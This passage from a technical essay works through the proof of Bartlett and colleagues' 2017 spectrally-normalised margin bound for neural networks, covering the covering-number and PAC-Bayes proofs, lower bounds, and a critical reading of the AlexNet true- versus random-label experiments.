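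The ramp has slope $1/\gamma$, and the proof bounds the change in the margin by twice the change in the outputs. Changing the outputs by $t$ therefore changes the loss by at most $2t/\gamma$, which puts $\gamma$ in the denominator of the bound.

The next step limits the gap by the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses,

$$\mathfrak R=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_{\xi}\,\sup_F\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\,\ell_\gamma\big(\text{margin of }F\text{ on }(x_i,y_i)\big),$$

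where each $\xi_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a fair coin and the supremum runs over the networks in the class. To see why this helps, imagine estimating test error on a second sample of the same size. The two samples are interchangeable, so swapping the $i$th examples on the toss of a coin changes nothing on average. The largest difference between the two samples' losses then becomes a sum with random signs, and splitting it into its two halves gives twice the Rademacher complexity. Lemma 3.1 of the 2017 paper gives the result: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

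$$\text{test error}\le\widehat{\mathcal R}_\gamma+2\mathfrak R+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

(The lemma as printed has $\ln(1/\delta)$, but its proof gives $\ln(2/\delta)$.)

With no limit on the weights, the class can fit any labels and $\mathfrak R$ is close to its maximum. For losses between 0 and 1, that maximum is about 1/2, which makes the bound at least 1. The proof therefore has to limit the norms of the weights. For now, let $s_i$ be a limit on the spectral norm of layer $i$ and $b_i$ a limit on $\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}$, both fixed in advance.

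### Covering one layer

A cover at scale $\epsilon$ is a finite set of points such that every member of the class lies within $\epsilon$ of one of them, and the covering number is the size of the smallest such set. For example, five points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at scale 0.1. A grid over a network's weights has one dimension per weight, and each dimension multiplies the number of points, so the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of weights. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this by covering a layer's outputs on the training data, using a sampling argument due to Bernard Maurey.

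Suppose a layer has $d$ inputs and $m$ units, and its weights have (2,1) norm at most $a$. Let $b$ be the length of the matrix of its inputs on all $n$ examples, where length means the square root of the summed squares. Each weight contributes one column of this matrix, multiplied by that weight, and the layer's outputs are the sum of these contributions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lengths of the contributions to one unit sum to at most $b$ times the length of that unit's weight vector. The (2,1) norm is the sum of the weight vectors' lengths, so the lengths of all the contributions sum to at most $ab$. This is why the (2,1) norm appears in the theorem.

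Now draw $k$ contributions at random, with probabilities proportional to their lengths, give them all the same length, and use their suitably scaled average in place of the full sum. The expected squared error is at most $a^2b^2/k$. Some particular draw must do at least as well as the average, so $k=a^2b^2/\epsilon^2$ draws are enough to come within $\epsilon$. There are $2dm$ possible contributions, counting both signs, and hence at most $(2dm)^k$ possible draws. Lemma 3.2 follows, where $\mathcal N$ is the covering number:

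$$\ln\mathcal N\le\left\lceil\frac{a^2b^2}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2dm).$$

Schapire and colleagues' proof for boosting used much the same approach with random committees of trees. In both proofs, the number of components enters only through a logarithm.

The method produces a much larger cover than necessary for small layers. The first layer in the earlier example, $A_1=2I$, has 16 weights, a (2,1) norm of 8 and a data norm of 100. Allowing a typical error of 0.1 per example means $\epsilon=10$, so $k=6{,}400$ and the logarithm of the cover's size is about 22,000. A plain grid over the 16 weights achieves the same precision with a logarithm of about 92. The method can do better than a grid for a layer with 3,072 inputs and 512 units, which has 1.57 million weights. The logarithm of the grid's size is then at least of that order, while the method multiplies $k$ by $\ln(2dm)$, which is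 only 15.

### Passing the cover through the layers

A network's second layer receives the first layer's outputs, which the cover has already replaced with approximations. Let $Z_i$ hold the true outputs of layer $i$ on all the training examples and $\widehat Z_i$ the approximate ones, with $\widehat Z_0=Z_0$. Choose $\widehat A_i$ from a cover for layer $i$ so that $\widehat A_i\widehat Z_{i-1}$ is within $\epsilon_i$ of $A_i\widehat Z_{i-1}$, and set $\widehat Z_i=\sigma_i(\widehat A_i\widehat Z_{i-1})$. Then

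$$\begin{aligned}\lVert Z_i-\widehat Z_i\rVert&\le\rho_i\lVert A_iZ_{i-1}-A_i\widehat Z_{i-1}\rVert+\rho_i\lVert A_i\widehat Z_{i-1}-\widehat A_i\widehat Z_{i-1}\rVert\\&\le\rho_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\,\lVert Z_{i-1}-\widehat Z_{i-1}\rVert+\rho_i\epsilon_i.\end{aligned}$$

Each layer can multiply the error it receives by up to its spectral norm, and it adds some error of its own. If three ReLU layers each have spectral norm 2, an error of 0.01 in the first layer's output can reach 0.04 at the network's output.

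Earlier layers also affect the bound because they can enlarge the data. The inputs to layer $i$ can have total length $\lVert X\rVert$ times the spectral norms of all the layers before it, and Maurey's argument requires more draws for longer inputs. The bound on the size of the cover for layer $i$ therefore contains the spectral norms of the layers before it and of the layers after it, which enlarge the error. Layer $i$'s own spectral norm is replaced by its (2,1) norm. Writing the result as the full product of spectral norms multiplied by $b_i/s_i$ gives the ratios in the correction factor.

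This chain can also use a dimension-based cover for each layer instead of the sampling argument. According to Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, several bounds based on the number of weights take this approach. Those bounds depend on the norms only through logarithms, but they grow with the size of the architecture.

### Dividing the error among the layers

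For each choice in one layer's cover there is a separate cover for the next layer, so the covering numbers multiply and their logarithms add. If layer $i$ is responsible for a share $\alpha_i$ of the final error $\epsilon$, and $r_i=b_i/s_i$, the total is proportional to

$$\sum_i\frac{r_i^2}{\alpha_i^2},\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

Setting the derivatives equal makes $r_i^2/\alpha_i^3$ the same for every layer, so $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $r_i^{2/3}$. Substituting this back gives $\big(\sum_i r_i^{2/3}\big)^3$. With ratios of 8 and 1, the best shares are 4/5 and 1/5, and the sum is $64/0.64+1/0.04=125$, compared with 260 for equal shares.

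Theorem 3.3 collects these factors. For all networks within the norm limits,

$$\ln\mathcal N\le\frac{\lVert X\rVert^2\ln(2W^2)}{\epsilon^2}\left(\prod_i\rho_i^2s_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i\left(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\right)^{2/3}\right)^3.$$

Apart from the factor of $\ln(2W^2)$, the right-hand side is $(\lVert X\rVert R_A/\epsilon)^2$ with the norms replaced by their limits. The next step takes the square root, which turns the cube into the power of 3/2 in $R_A$.

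The labels do not appear in Theorem 3.3. They affect the losses, but the same cover of the outputs works for any labelling of the images. For given norm limits, the theorem therefore gives the same complexity bound for true and random labels. The final bound can differ only because training on random labels produces different weights or different margins.

### From covers to the final bound

For a finite list of $N$ vectors, the best match with random signs grows only like $\sqrt{\ln N}$. One could cover the losses at a single scale, apply this fact to the cover and add the approximation error. Since $\ln\mathcal N$ has the form $R/\epsilon^2$, where $R$ grows in proportion to $n$, the best choice of scale would give a bound that shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. Dudley's entropy integral combines covers at all scales instead. It moves from a coarse approximation to finer ones, and each correction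 is short, so it costs little even though the list of possible corrections is long:

$$\mathfrak R\le\frac{12}{n}\int_\alpha^{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N(\epsilon)}\,d\epsilon+\frac{4\alpha}{\sqrt n}.$$

This holds for every $\alpha>0$, where $\alpha$ is the finest scale used. The integrand is $\sqrt R/\epsilon$, so the integral is $\sqrt R\,\ln(\sqrt n/\alpha)$. Taking $\alpha=1/n$ makes the integral $\tfrac32\sqrt R\ln n$, and the rate improves to $1/\sqrt n$ up to a logarithmic factor.

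The constant of 72 in Lemma A.8 is the product of 12 from Dudley's integral, 3/2 from the choice of $\alpha$, 2 from the slope of the ramp loss and 2 from Lemma 3.1. Two steps are easy to tighten. The margin changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the Euclidean change in the outputs, but the proof uses a factor of 2. Lemma A.8 also rounds $\sqrt{\ln(2W^2)}$ up to $\ln(2W)$. For CIFAR-10 with $W=3{,}072$, tightening both steps would lower the multiplier from 6,800 to about 2,300, which is still far too large to make the bound informative.

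The last step removes the limits fixed in advance by using the division into cases described earlier. A norm in its $k$th case contributes a factor of $1/(k(k+1))$ to that case's share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. These factors sum to 1 over all $k$, so adding up the failure probabilities with a union bound gives a total of at most $\delta$.

This union bound loosens the result relatively little. For an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with $\gamma=1$, where each layer has spectral norm 10 and (2,1) norm 1,000, the last term of Lemma A.9 is about 0.15 at 95% confidence. This term accounts for the division into cases and the chance of an unlucky sample. A term of that size would matter in a bound close to the true error, but here the complexity term is many orders of magnitude larger.

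### Where the slack enters

The inequality that carries the cover through the layers assumes that every layer stretches the incoming error by the most it can stretch any vector. On a real example, many ReLUs output zero and block any error that reaches them. Nagarajan notes that the derivative of one layer's signals with respect to an earlier layer's is the product of only the active parts of the weight matrices. This derivative determines roughly how much an error grows if the error is too small to switch any unit on or off. Bartlett and colleagues ask whether an average measured on the data could replace the worst-case constants, and later bounds use this idea.

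The product of spectral norms is also too large when the layers do not line up, as in the earlier two-layer example, and the excess can be much greater than it was there. Take ten layers of width 2 that alternate between

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with ReLUs in between. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 1,024. But every second layer undoes the one before it, and the network as a whole has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

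Replacing the product of the spectral norms with the norm of the matrices' product would not give a valid bound. Suppose the first layer sends a number $x$ to $(x,-x)$ and the second adds its two inputs. The product of the matrices is zero, but with a ReLU between the layers, the network computes $|x|$.

The correction factor can make the bound loose even when the product of spectral norms is exact. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, consider networks with one ReLU unit per layer. At any depth, these networks compute the same functions as a single ReLU unit, so their true complexity does not depend on depth. The correction factor is still at least $L^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for 100 layers. Golowich and colleagues also point out that the bound becomes trivial once the depth reaches about $n^{1/3}$, even if the product of spectral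 norms and input length stays constant. For CIFAR-10 that is about 37 layers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The bound is also loose because it covers every network with the given norms, including any that SGD would never find. A network trained on photographs may belong to a much smaller and simpler class, but the proof uses nothing about the training algorithm except the final norms and margins. In some settings this kind of uniform guarantee is necessarily vacuous, as a later section explains.

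### The lower bound

Some of this cost is unavoidable. Theorem 3.4 of the 2017 paper concerns the class of ReLU networks with a single output whose spectral norms have a product of at most $r$. It gives a constant $c>0$ such that the Rademacher complexity of their outputs is at least

$$c\,\frac{\lVert X\rVert\,r}{n}.$$

(The published statement leaves out the $1/n$, which its own definition of Rademacher complexity requires.)

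The proof shows that the class contains many linear functions. For any vector $a$ of length at most $r/2$, the first layer computes $\langle a,x\rangle$ and $-\langle a,x\rangle$, the middle layers pass on their positive parts unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first. Since $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, the output is $\langle a,x\rangle$. The first and last layers each contribute a factor of $\sqrt2$ to the product of spectral norms, so the product is $2\|a\|$, which is at most $r$. These linear functions are enough to match random signs to the stated degree.

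The upper bound contains the same factor $\lVert X\rVert r/n$, so any upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of this class must include the product. Limiting the correction factor as well would not remove the product, because the networks just described already have nearly the smallest correction factor possible for their depth. With $M_i=0$, each layer's (2,1) norm is at most twice its spectral norm.

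Theorem 3.4 does not show that the correction factor is necessary, though later work has partly filled this gap. Golowich and colleagues proved that any bound based only on limits on the spectral norms must include a factor of $\sqrt h$, where $h$ is the width of the network. For networks with more than one layer, their construction needs a nonlinear function that acts on several units together. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, obtained the same factor for two-layer networks with ordinary ReLUs and one output.

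The 2017 correction factor can be as large as about $h$ for these two-layer networks. A bound by Golowich and colleagues uses Frobenius norms and grows only like $\sqrt h$ here, because a hidden layer's Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt h$ times its spectral norm. In the worst case, then, the 2017 bound is too large by a factor of about $\sqrt h$, or 23 for 512 hidden units. The Frobenius bound is not generally better for deep networks, since it multiplies the Frobenius norms of all the layers.

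Theorem 3.4 also concerns the outputs before the ramp loss caps them. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) explain in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that a large Rademacher complexity for the outputs need not mean that the classifier requires many examples. Doubling the permitted length of the weights in a class of linear functions doubles the outputs, and therefore the Rademacher complexity. But a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can separate only about $d$ points in every possible way, however long its weight vector. Nong and Ledent similarly argue that lower bounds of this kind reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class, and do not cover bounded losses or spectral norms of around 1.

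Vardi and colleagues answered the point about bounded losses for networks with one hidden layer. They counted how many points a class can shatter with outputs at least $\epsilon$ above or below a common threshold. For ReLU networks with limited spectral norms and inputs of sufficiently high dimension, the number is at least of order

$$\frac{(\text{product of spectral norms}\times\text{input length})^2\,h}{\epsilon^2}.$$

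Both the product and the width therefore affect the number of examples that learning requires in the worst case. The width matters because of the nonlinearity. An $h\times h$ matrix with random entries of $\pm1/\sqrt h$ typically has a spectral norm below a constant that does not depend on $h$. Replacing each entry with its absolute value raises the norm to $\sqrt h$. A ReLU has a similar effect because of its kink at zero.

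The width factor disappears if the nonlinearity is smooth enough, and for certain convolutional networks with one hidden layer. AlexNet is convolutional but has many layers, so none of these results determines how much of AlexNet's correction factor is necessary.

Replacing the product with the true Lipschitz constant would tighten the bound by at most a factor of 2 for the linear functions in Theorem 3.4, since their product is only twice their Lipschitz constant. The gain could be much larger for other networks, but the Lipschitz constant alone gives a very weak bound in high dimensions. Golowich and colleagues derive a bound for all Lipschitz functions of the input, and it falls only like $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the input dimension. With $d=3{,}072$, going from one example to 50,000 lowers it by about 0.4%. A useful bound needs some further restriction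 on the networks, and the (2,1) norms provide one.

### A second proof, by PAC-Bayes

Soon after the first preprint of the 2017 paper, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro derived a similar bound without covering numbers in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017). They worked out how much random noise can be added to the trained weights before the network's answers change.

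PAC-Bayes theorems apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the distribution of weights used after training is from the prior, a distribution fixed before seeing the data. Here the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$ in every weight, and the random network has the trained weights $w$ plus Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. The KL divergence is then $\lVert w\rVert^2/(2\tau^2)$, so the bound improves as the noise grows.

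To find out how much noise is acceptable, Neyshabur and colleagues follow it through the layers. Let $U_i$ be the noise in layer $i$, with a spectral norm of at most $1/L$ times that of $A_i$, and let $B$ be the greatest possible input length. The change in the output is then at most

$$eB\left(\prod_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\right)\sum_i\frac{\lVert U_i\rVert_\sigma}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma}.$$

The constant $e$ comes from the inequality $(1+1/L)^L\le e$, because each of the $L$ noisy layers can stretch a vector by at most $1+1/L$ times as much as the original layer.

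The result still has to apply to the trained network without noise. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every output by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. Restricting the noise to cases where this holds at most roughly doubles the KL divergence. With this restriction, the difference between any two outputs changes by less than $\gamma/2$. If the original network misclassifies an image, every noisy version therefore has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on it. If a noisy version has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on a training image, the original has a margin below $\gamma$. A PAC-Bayes bound on the noisy networks at threshold $\gamma/2$ thus gives a bound on the original network at threshold $\gamma$.

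Random noise has a fairly small spectral norm for its total size. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, noise with standard deviation $\tau$ has a Frobenius norm of about $1{,}000\tau$. For an eight-layer network, the proof's limit on its spectral norm is only about $144\tau$. Neyshabur and colleagues first rescale the layers to have equal spectral norms, which does not change what a ReLU network computes, and then choose the largest $\tau$ that keeps the change in output below $\gamma/4$. Since the prior must not depend on the trained weights, they carry this out for a grid of possible spectral norms and combine the results with a union bound. The bound on test error is

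$$\widehat L_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\prod_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\lVert A_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{Ln}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right),$$

where $\widehat L_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, $h$ is the greatest width and $F$ marks the Frobenius norm.

The product of spectral norms is the same as before. Instead of the 2017 correction factor, this bound has

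$$L\sqrt h\left(\sum_i\frac{\lVert A_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Bartlett and colleagues show in two steps that this never improves on theirs, leaving logarithms aside. The (2,1) norm of a layer is at most $\sqrt h$ times its Frobenius norm. And for any $L$ positive ratios,

$$\left(\sum_i r_i^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}\le L\left(\sum_i r_i^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

With ratios of 8 and 1, the left-hand side is 11.2 and the right-hand side is $\sqrt{260}\approx 16.1$. The covering proof would also have given $\sqrt{260}$ if each layer had an equal share of the error. The PAC-Bayes proof uses the same amount of noise in every layer after rescaling, which rules out a larger share of the error for layers that are harder to cover.

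The two correction factors are equal when all layers have the same ratio and all units have weight vectors of the same length, as in the earlier worked example, where both are 11.3. They differ most when a few units hold most of the weight. If each layer has width 1,000 and a single unit in it holds all the weight, the PAC-Bayes factor is about 32 times larger.

The PAC-Bayes bound was initially better for typical dense networks, because the norm in the original 2017 preprint can be much larger than $\sqrt h$ times the Frobenius norm for dense matrices. After the change to the (2,1) norm, Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledged that the revised bound was strictly better than theirs.

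Both proofs give bounds that contain the product of spectral norms, but this is weak evidence that the product is the right measure of a trained network. Both use a worst-case estimate of how much a small change grows as it passes through the layers. The change is an approximation error in one proof and noise in the other, so the two bounds are loose for the same reason.

Neyshabur and colleagues also work out when such bounds could be tighter than bounds based on the number of weights. In the most favourable case, the margin is about as large as the product of the spectral norms times the input length. Even then, their bound beats the VC bound only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below $\sqrt{h/L}$ times its spectral norm, so a few singular values must account for much of the Frobenius norm. By the same calculation, the ratio of the (2,1) norm to the spectral norm must be well below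 $h/\sqrt L$. For eight layers of width 512, this threshold is 181, and the largest possible ratio is 512. A matrix of unstructured random weights does not meet either condition, so these bounds can improve on counting weights only if training gives the weights some structure.

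## The original experiment: AlexNet on true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, one of the designs that Zhang and colleagues had already fitted to random labels, to see how normalised margins behave in practice. They used plain SGD with a step size of 0.01, without batch normalisation, weight decay or any other regularisation. They kept these settings, including the step size, the same for every dataset and labelling, so differences between their margin distributions cannot come from different training choices, although they could still come from chance.

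They divided each training margin by $R_A\lVert X\rVert/n$, with the preprint's entrywise $\ell_1$ norm in $R_A$. (As noted earlier, the choice of norm made a negligible difference.)

### Raw and normalised margins

At the end of training, the raw margins of the true-label and random-label networks have similar distributions. After normalisation, the distributions separate, with the random-label network's distribution closer to zero.

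This separation must come from the weights, because both networks have the same training images and therefore the same $\lVert X\rVert/n$. $R_A$ is a single number for each network, so dividing by it rescales all 50,000 margins equally and leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. Since the raw distributions were similar, the normalised ones differ almost entirely because $R_A$ is larger for the random-label network. The size of the difference depends on the ratio of the random-label network's $R_A$ to the true-label network's.

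The random-label network thus needs larger weights, as measured by $R_A$, to reach ordinary margins, for reasons discussed in the next section. The comparison does not show that $R_A$ is the only measure that would reveal this difference. Bartlett and colleagues tried three norms in the correction factor, and the results barely changed. All three leave the product of spectral norms in place, so the product is probably responsible for most of the separation between true and random labels.

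*Distribution of Classification Margins* (Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with natural and one with randomised labels. Each had five layers and 273,546 parameters. Banburski and colleagues divided each network's margins by a product of its layer norms, with no correction factor, and ranked the 50,000 results from smallest to largest. The natural-label network had the larger margin at every rank, so its cumulative curve is lower everywhere. The researchers also split the range of each network's 100 smallest margins into ten equal bins. The lowest bin held one image for natural labels and 14 for random labels. This is still only one network per labelling, but the design, software and divisor differed from those of the 2017 experiment.

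### What happens during training

Bartlett and colleagues also plotted the generalisation gap over training alongside the product of spectral norms. They call this product the Lipschitz constant, though it is only an upper bound on that constant. The product rises as the gap grows, and both are larger for the network trained on random labels. They report that the Euclidean norm of all the weights does not track the gap in this way.

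The product is clearly flawed as a measure of generalisation because it keeps growing after the gap has levelled off. The gap cannot exceed 1, but SGD can keep enlarging the weights after the network classifies every training image correctly. Dividing the product by the margins removes this growth, and the resulting curve falls slightly over time. Bartlett and colleagues compare this to boosting, where margin bounds stay flat or improve with more trees.

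The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. The product of spectral norms and the error rate have no common scale, so Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the product to make the two random-label curves meet. Only the shapes of the curves and the distance between the true-label and random-label curves are meaningful. Two quantities that both rise early in training will also look correlated even if they are barely related. The plot shows the product divided by the margin only for true labels, so it does not show whether this ratio distinguishes true from random labels throughout training. Bartlett and colleagues also do not specify how they reduced 50,000 margins to the one number they divided by.

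Another plot shows the distribution of normalised margins for CIFAR-10 after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 epochs (passes through the training set). The distributions converge even though the weights do not. This matters for the main comparison, which would otherwise depend on when training stopped. However, the plot covers only the true labels. A network trained on random labels takes longer to reach zero training error, so it has less time afterwards to improve its margins. Some of the separation between the true-label and random-label distributions might shrink if both networks trained for much longer, and a matching plot for random labels would have shown whether it does.

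### Other datasets

Bartlett and colleagues then trained the same network on several other datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, and many methods reach a test error of about 1% on it. CIFAR-100 contains colour photographs in 100 classes. For the last dataset, they replaced the CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise with the same first- and second-order statistics, such as the mean and variance.

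The table lists the position of each distribution next to the generalisation gap. The gaps of 0.9 follow from the ten-way random guessing described earlier, if the network fits its training set and the noise images are unrelated to their labels.

| Training set | Normalised margins | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Far to the right of CIFAR-10 | Very small |
| CIFAR-10 | Right of CIFAR-10 with random labels | About 0.3 |
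| CIFAR-100 | About the same as CIFAR-10 with random labels | Large, but no figure given |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | Left of CIFAR-10 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, random labels | Slightly left of CIFAR-10 with random labels | 0.9 |
| Gaussian images | Left of CIFAR-10 with random labels | 0.9 |

The MNIST results are the most convincing of these. The true-label margin distribution is far to the right of CIFAR-10's, as expected for an easy task, and randomising the labels moves it to the left of CIFAR-10's. So simpler images or smaller pixel values alone don't explain the large margins on MNIST.

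Measured by normalised margins, CIFAR-100 is about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100, but a network trained on CIFAR-100's true labels does learn something about new images, unlike one trained on random labels. If the generalisation gap on CIFAR-100 were 0.6, for example, normalised margins would have failed to distinguish it from the gap of 0.9 on random labels.

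The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also changes the images, the number of classes and the number of training examples per class. Bartlett and colleagues mistakenly describe the two datasets as having the same images, with CIFAR-10 merging the 100 classes into ten groups. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the classes of both. CIFAR-100 has no aeroplanes, cats or dogs, which are three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and its own classes form 20 groups. It has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. More classes can also lower the margin directly, because the margin subtracts the largest of 99 competing outputs instead of nine.

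The last two rows of the table raise a different problem. Random-label MNIST, random-label CIFAR-10 and the Gaussian images all have a gap of 0.9, but their distributions are in different places. Normalised margins must therefore reflect something besides the gap, perhaps how hard the training set is to fit. Training speed also distinguishes true from random labels, but it puts the noise images in a different order. Zhang and colleagues' networks started to converge sooner on noise images than on photographs with random labels, whereas the noise images look harder when judged by normalised margins. The two groups may not have generated their noise in quite the same way.

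### Weight decay and noisy images

Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins. Bartlett and colleagues tried strengths of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ on CIFAR-10, and none shifted the margin distribution to the right compared with training without weight decay. They note that this fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that regularisation improves test error only a little.

Weight decay had no clear effect on either normalised margins or test error. This fits a link between the two, but the result follows partly from how the margins are normalised. They do not depend on the overall scale of each layer, so weight decay can affect them only if it does more than shrink the layers. The result is also weak support for the link, because any quantity unaffected by weight decay would fit equally well. A treatment that clearly improves test error, such as changing the architecture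 from a perceptron to Inception, would have been more informative.

In the remaining experiment, Bartlett and colleagues added uniform noise at a scale of 0.15 to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins. The network's answer changed on 5.86% of them, compared with 0.04% for images with high margins. Since 5.86% of 100 images is not a whole number, the figure is presumably an average over repeated draws of the noise. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that low-margin images may be more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost imperceptibly to make a network misclassify them.

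The difference is large and in the expected direction, since within one network a higher margin guarantees a greater safety distance. But random noise is a much milder test than an adversarial change, which someone chooses because it makes the network misclassify the image. The experiment also provides no evidence about which divisor to use, because all the images pass through the same network, and dividing their margins by the same $R_A$ doesn't change their order.

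### Does the theorem predict the order?

The bound for the random-label network must be about 0.9 or more if the theorem's guarantee holds for its training sample. The true-label network's bound could in principle be lower, but the theorem would have predicted the separation of the margins only if that bound were actually below 0.9.

To see why, write $p_{\text{true}}(\bar\gamma)$ and $p_{\text{random}}(\bar\gamma)$ for the share of each network's normalised margins that are at most $\bar\gamma$, and $C$ for the constant and logarithms, as before. Suppose that for some $\bar\gamma$,

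$$p_{\text{true}}(\bar\gamma)+\frac{C}{\bar\gamma}<0.9.$$

For the random-label network, the same sum has to be at least about 0.9 at every $\bar\gamma$. Since $C$ is practically the same for both networks, subtracting $C/\bar\gamma$ gives $p_{\text{true}}(\bar\gamma)<p_{\text{random}}(\bar\gamma)$. The true-label curve would therefore have to be lower, at least at that value of $\bar\gamma$, and we would not need an experiment to show this.

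With the published constants, though, the condition cannot hold at this sample size, however well the training goes. A network of the kind covered by the theorem outputs zero when its input is zero. The length of its output is therefore at most the product of spectral norms times the length of the input, and no margin can exceed $\sqrt2$ times that. The correction factor is at least $L^{3/2}$ when $M_i=0$. Putting these together, the average normalised margin over the training set satisfies

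$$\text{average normalised margin}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{2n}}{L^{3/2}}.$$

For 50,000 images, this is 316 for a one-layer network and 14 for an eight-layer network such as the standard AlexNet, whereas $C$ is at least 6,800.

That difference makes the bound vacuous for every threshold. The ramp loss of a correctly classified image with normalised margin $\bar m$ is at least $1-\bar m/\bar\gamma$. Averaging over a training set with no errors and adding the complexity term gives

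$$\text{bound}\;\ge\;1+\frac{C-\text{average normalised margin}}{\bar\gamma},$$

which is above 1 whenever $C$ exceeds the average margin. Tightening the two loose steps in the proof that the previous section described would lower $C$ only to about 2,300. For an eight-layer network, $C$ would have to be below about 12.6 before the bound could drop under 0.9, even if every margin were as large as possible.

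Real networks are much further from that point. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (Hsu, Ji, Telgarsky and colleagues, 2021) computed standard bounds for a ResNet with 6.7% test error on CIFAR-10. The bounds were about $10^{15}$, while the observed gap was about $10^{-1}$.

The theorem is compatible with any order at numbers like these, and the order can be reversed in practice. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the 2017 pattern on small subsets of MNIST and then reversed it, as a later section describes.

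The separation of the margins on CIFAR-10 is therefore an empirical finding about networks trained by SGD. The theorem did suggest what to divide the margins by, and a less principled choice might have missed the pattern. The bound may also have the right form and only a far too large constant, in which case the plots would show the relevant quantity up to a constant factor. I think that is the most sympathetic reading of the experiment, but it is a conjecture about trained networks that the theorem does not support by itself.

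### What the design leaves open

The published abstract describes the bound, the Lipschitz constants and the gaps as "in direct correlation". In the abstract for their conference talk, Bartlett and colleagues went further, calling normalised margins "strongly predictive of neural network generalization performance" and the normalisation "critical" to this. The CIFAR-10 results are good evidence for the second claim, because the raw margins failed to separate true from random labels. "Predictive" is harder to justify from six training sets and one architecture, with gaps that are mostly either small or close to the maximum. The paper reports no correlation coefficient and no measure of how far apart two distributions are. It also shows only one curve per condition, so readers cannot judge how much the distributions would vary between random starts.

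The figures make this harder to assess, because the only number on the horizontal axis of the density plots is zero. One NeurIPS referee for Bartlett and colleagues' paper asked for tick marks on every plot, because without a scale readers could not tell whether two distributions were further apart in one plot than in another. The referee also asked for a plot of the average raw and normalised margins during training. The published version has neither. Readers can see which distribution is further to the right, but they cannot recover a normalised margin or calculate the bound.

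The 2017 experiment also tested only fully true and fully random labels. Hsu and colleagues later permuted 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the labels and trained a six-layer network on each version. They then trained a simpler network to imitate each one and examined the normalised margins of the imitations. Permuting 25% of the labels shrank these margins considerably. This provides some evidence about intermediate levels of label noise, though only for the simpler networks and not for the originals.

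The main difficulty is that nobody set the margins independently of the labels, and a larger sample of networks would not fix this. Randomising the labels makes the training set harder to fit, which appears to lower the normalised margins. It also makes the labels of new images unpredictable, which fixes the test error at 90% whatever the margins are. The comparison can therefore show that small margins and a large generalisation gap occur together, but not that one produces the other. Testing that would require changing the margins while keeping the labels the same.

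Bartlett and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation, and they left several questions open. They asked whether other norms would suit practical networks better, and whether stronger lower bounds might rule out such improvements. They also asked whether someone could design a regulariser that increases normalised margins, as researchers had done for boosting, since weight decay evidently does not. Such a regulariser would have allowed researchers to test causation by changing the margins directly. Their theorem applies to any network with large margins relative to its weights. The most basic gap they identified was the lack of an analysis showing that SGD finds such networks when the labels are true.

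## Why random labels lead to smaller margins: what is proved about training

When two similar images have different labels, a network that fits both must change its outputs sharply over a short distance. With true labels, a near-copy of a cat photograph is rarely labelled as a truck, but random labels are assigned without regard to similarity. A steeper function needs a larger product of spectral norms, so the same raw margin gives a smaller normalised margin.

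### Conflicting neighbours

Suppose two inputs $x$ and $x'$ lie at distance $r$ and have different labels $y$ and $y'$. A network $F$ with Lipschitz constant $K$ fits each of them with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}2\gamma&\le\big[F(x)_y-F(x)_{y'}\big]+\big[F(x')_{y'}-F(x')_y\big]\\&=\big[F(x)_y-F(x')_y\big]-\big[F(x)_{y'}-F(x')_{y'}\big]\\&\le\sqrt2\,\lVert F(x)-F(x')\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt2\,Kr,\end{aligned}$$

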